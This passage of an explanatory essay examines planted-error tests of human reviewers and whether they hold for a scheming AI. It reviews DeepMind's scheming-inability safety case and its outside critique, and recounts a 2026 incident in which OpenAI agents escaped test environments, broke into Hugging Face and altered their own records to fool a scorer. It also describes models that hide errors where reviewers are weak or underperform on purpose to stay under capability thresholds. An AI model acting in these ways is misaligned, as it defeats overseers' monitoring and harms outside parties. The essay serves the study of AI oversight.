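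Testing can also change how well people review. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round. After seeing how their programs had actually performed, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second. Some of that gain may be practice, but feedback on planted errors probably makes reviewers better. Airports count on this too. People are worse at spotting things they rarely see, and fake threats keep screeners expecting them. A company that earns a credit this way should keep planting errors, because its reviewers may not catch errors at the measured rate once it stops.

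Even a good result goes out of date as the AI, the workload and the reviewers change. Suppose the true share of errors caught falls from 90% to 70%. If the company plants 20 errors a month and investigates whenever clerks miss five or more, it has a 76% chance of noticing the fall in the first month. While the share was still 90%, it would investigate needlessly about one month in 23. Testing once a year would be cheaper, but the company might rely on an outdated figure for many months.

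However often a company tests its reviewers, it can't measure whether they will catch kinds of errors that nobody has thought to plant. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the 100 planted errors resemble those in real papers, and the same is true of any list a company draws up. A new model may make a kind of mistake that its predecessors never made, and reviewers who catch 299 familiar errors in a row may miss it every time. The company can add the new error to its test once somebody discovers it. But if the first such error could kill a patient or permanently empty an account, the company needs evidence that the AI rarely makes dangerous errors of any kind.

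## Does the rule work for an AI that might hide its errors?

Planted-error tests treat an AI's mistakes as accidents. A payment agent that enters wrong amounts by accident is no more likely to do so when the clerk is in a hurry. But a scheming agent, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, might make errors where it expects nobody to notice.

If assurance should be stricter where people are unlikely to catch errors, the developer of an AI that might hide its errors needs very strong evidence that it is safe. This is hard to act on because the usual tests don't show how many of such an AI's errors people would catch, and nobody knows how to produce evidence that strong for a large AI model.

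### DeepMind's argument

In its 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argues in two steps that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had the wrong goals:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming AI needs two abilities. One is *situational awareness*, which means working out and using relevant facts about where it is running. The other is *stealth*, the ability to get around oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans.
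2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind therefore doesn't have to show that the model's goals are good, which is much harder. The argument would also make the planted-error test valid again. If an AI can't hide its errors, the share of ordinary mistakes that reviewers catch is still a reasonable guide to the share they will catch in future.

DeepMind bases the first step on a comparison with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. This is a reasonable starting point, since companies trust thousands of people with valuable systems and rarely suffer a disaster.

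The second step relies on tests. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5*, the model never succeeded on eight of 11 tests of situational awareness, with 50 attempts at each. It rarely succeeded on three of the five stealth tests. On the other two, it did about as well as people, succeeding roughly 44% and 35% of the time.

These results are better evidence that a model is weak at the task than that it can't do it. A model that fails 50 times in a row could still have a success rate of almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate could matter if thousands of employees use the model every day.

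The results also go out of date. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the next major model passed 3 of the 11 awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests. Google judged this to be below its threshold for concern, but considered the research too new to set explicit criteria for how much of this risk was acceptable.

### What the outside reviewers concluded

The six reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the safety case. They first read it separately to avoid influencing one another. Then they worked out how the AI could cause harm, looked for flaws in each step of the argument and wrote counterarguments. They set out to show that the system was unsafe because a developer tends to look for evidence that it is safe.

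DeepMind had not said how much harm counts as severe. The reviewers chose a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The table gives a main reason for each of their ratings, which together pointed to high criticality:

| Factor | Rating | A main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Highest level | Possible outcomes include attacks on energy or water supplies and help with making biological weapons |
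| Exposure | Substantial | Even if only DeepMind's staff use the model, they build technology with worldwide effects |
| Controllability | Can't be assumed to be high | DeepMind doesn't say who reviews the AI's work, how fast they can step in or how they would shut it down |

The reviewers say that similar ratings for a car or an aircraft would trigger the strictest requirements. Engineers would need a formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets, several independent kinds of evidence and an independent assessment. DeepMind's published case consists mainly of descriptions of three threats and a set of behavioral tests.

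The reviewers considered the tests moderate evidence that Gemini does badly on tasks of this kind, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. Nine of the 11 awareness tests are variations on one task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. DeepMind also tested the model mostly without the tools, memory and internal documents that employees would give it.

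Those documents also weaken the first step of the argument, because an AI with poor situational awareness could still have the facts it needs if an employee had already supplied them. If either ability alone can be enough for severe harm, DeepMind has to show that Gemini lacks both.

This criticism also has limits. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. DeepMind may have an unpublished hazard analysis or description of its oversight that they didn't see. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. Some of their objections concern departures from a safety case format that one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop.

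The controllability rating therefore means DeepMind has not publicly shown its oversight would work, not that the oversight is poor. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field, and they praise DeepMind for setting out its argument more openly than most developers.

Meeting the strictest requirements may not be possible yet. Systems that could cause severe harm typically need a chance of failure of around one in a billion, and the reviewers know of no way to demonstrate that by testing alone. Demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion tests without a failure. Even that many would prove little if the AI could recognize tests and behave well only during them.

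### Great harm without any concealment

The reviewers also cite two accidents to challenge DeepMind's comparison with employees. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the cost to the British economy alone at up to £2.3 billion. The other accident is the faulty software deployment that cost Knight Capital over $460 million.

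In both cases, a company accepted one bad change to an important system, and the damage spread faster than people could stop it. The problem was obvious as soon as the computers crashed, and getting the change accepted hadn't required exceptional stealth. An AI that wanted to cause similar damage would have to hide its purpose only until somebody approved the change.

These examples don't refute DeepMind's premise. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, picked out afterwards from an enormous number of software changes that did no such damage. They therefore can't show how often a deliberate saboteur would succeed. But they make it hard to believe that only the most skilled people could cause severe harm. Someone who wanted to send out a faulty update might not need much more skill than the people who did it by mistake.

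The comparison also assumes that AI resembles an employee in the ways that matter for oversight. Employees usually know that sabotage could cost them their job or their freedom, even if nobody stops them in time. It isn't clear that similar consequences would deter an AI. DeepMind acknowledges that AI may work faster than people can follow, and that companies may supervise it less closely to save money.

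A company's employees are also different people with different aims, so one saboteur among 1,000 employees doesn't mean the others are saboteurs too. But if a company runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a hidden goal, all of them may have that goal.

### Why a test on honest errors can mislead

A faulty steering motor is equally likely to jam whether or not the driver is watching the road. Car engineers can therefore test a sample of drivers and use the result to predict how others will cope. A scheming AI's errors could depend on what it expects reviewers to miss, so a test of reviewers might not predict how well they catch errors in real use.

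Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors planted in an AI's code. Four-fifths of the planted errors are easy to spot, and reviewers catch 98% of them. The remaining fifth are hard to spot, and reviewers catch 58%. The table shows what happens if the mix of easy and hard errors changes but reviewers still catch the same percentage of each type.

| Share of the AI's errors that are hard to spot | Share of all errors caught |
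|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test | 90% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 100% | 58% |

If the AI makes only the hard errors, reviewers miss 42% of them instead of 10%. A developer who relied on reviewers catching 90% of errors would let through more than four times as many as planned.

Planting more errors would give a more precise figure, but still for the wrong mixture of errors. Separate results for each kind of error help more, because the developer can then use the 58% figure. However, these results cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

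A better test would have skilled people, or another AI, deliberately try to get errors past the reviewers. Chan and colleagues propose a sabotage experiment of this kind, though it mainly measures automated oversight. If reviewers caught 70% of the errors that such an opponent tried to hide, the developer should use 70% instead of 90%. Even this figure would apply only to an AI no better at hiding errors than the opponent.

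Most AI products don't need such a demanding test. An AI that can only suggest acne creams from a short list has few ways to cause severe harm, whatever its goals. There is also little evidence so far that models pursue secret long-term plans. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5, but attributed the sabotage it observed largely to models playing along with scenarios they recognized as fictional, or pursuing an assigned goal too single-mindedly. The second cause is still concerning, because an AI may hide what it did just to get a good score.

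### What OpenAI noticed, and when

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environments during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows how much can go wrong even when people see the warning signs. The June alert described below comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and the other dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

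| Date | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It later rebuilt the affected system and resumed its tests |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems |
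| July 19 | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible |

The investigation that uncovered the attack came about seven weeks after the first sighting and six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

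People saw the agents' behavior but didn't recognize how serious it was. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board that the internal team had seen in May. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how hard it is to count hidden actions, even after the fact. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. In about 7% of cases, the agent had altered part of its record.

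The alterations METR found were small, obvious trials. When agents explained why they were interested in altering records, they said they wanted to fool an automated scorer, not people. They often discussed this openly in their written reasoning, so an attempt at concealment can sometimes expose the AI.

But the 7% is probably too low. The investigators had to rely on AI tools to search the records, and those tools missed some alterations the investigators knew about. METR also warns that sufficiently successful tampering might leave no trace. It doubts that this happened, because it would have expected to find some imperfect attempts that were more ambitious than the trials. Nobody can calculate what share of the alterations the investigators found, because the total is unknown.

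### What deeper outside scrutiny would involve

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked mainly from published documents, while METR could read unpublished records and question OpenAI's researchers. But OpenAI and METR agreed in advance on which questions METR would answer, and these did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which someone rating controllability would most want to know.

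*Frontier AI Auditing* describes what outside scrutiny would involve at each of its four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 corresponds to the best of current practice. The paper recommends it as a starting point for every developer of the most capable AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more unpublished information and looks at risks across the whole company. Auditors rely less on what the company tells them. This is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers.
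- Levels 3 and 4 would take still less on trust, but they aren't feasible yet. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Auditors with this kind of access could answer some questions DeepMind's reviewers could not. They could examine how the company oversees its AI, interview the people responsible and study how it trained the model. The paper also recommends that each audit state the assumptions it depends on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold, so a major change to the model could trigger a new review.

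Level 4, the highest audit level, concerns deception by the company. But a company can be honest with its auditors and still be wrong about its AI. Access to a model's internal workings may help auditors look for hidden goals, though a Level 4 audit would not by itself prove that there were none.

DeepMind has since made its own process stricter. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the outside review, sets a threshold for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses. It will add safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable.

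Tying extra scrutiny to a model's abilities is sensible because it spares simpler systems an unnecessary test. But Google runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it requires a full safety case only at higher thresholds. An outside auditor would be most useful here, since a model that did badly on purpose could stay below the threshold and avoid the additional checks.

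Until developers have better evidence, they can limit what the AI can do. For example, a company that already restricts its payment agent to verified suppliers could also limit the total the agent pays out each day. This would cap the daily loss whether wrong payments were accidental or deliberate, as long as the agent couldn't change the limit or the list of suppliers.
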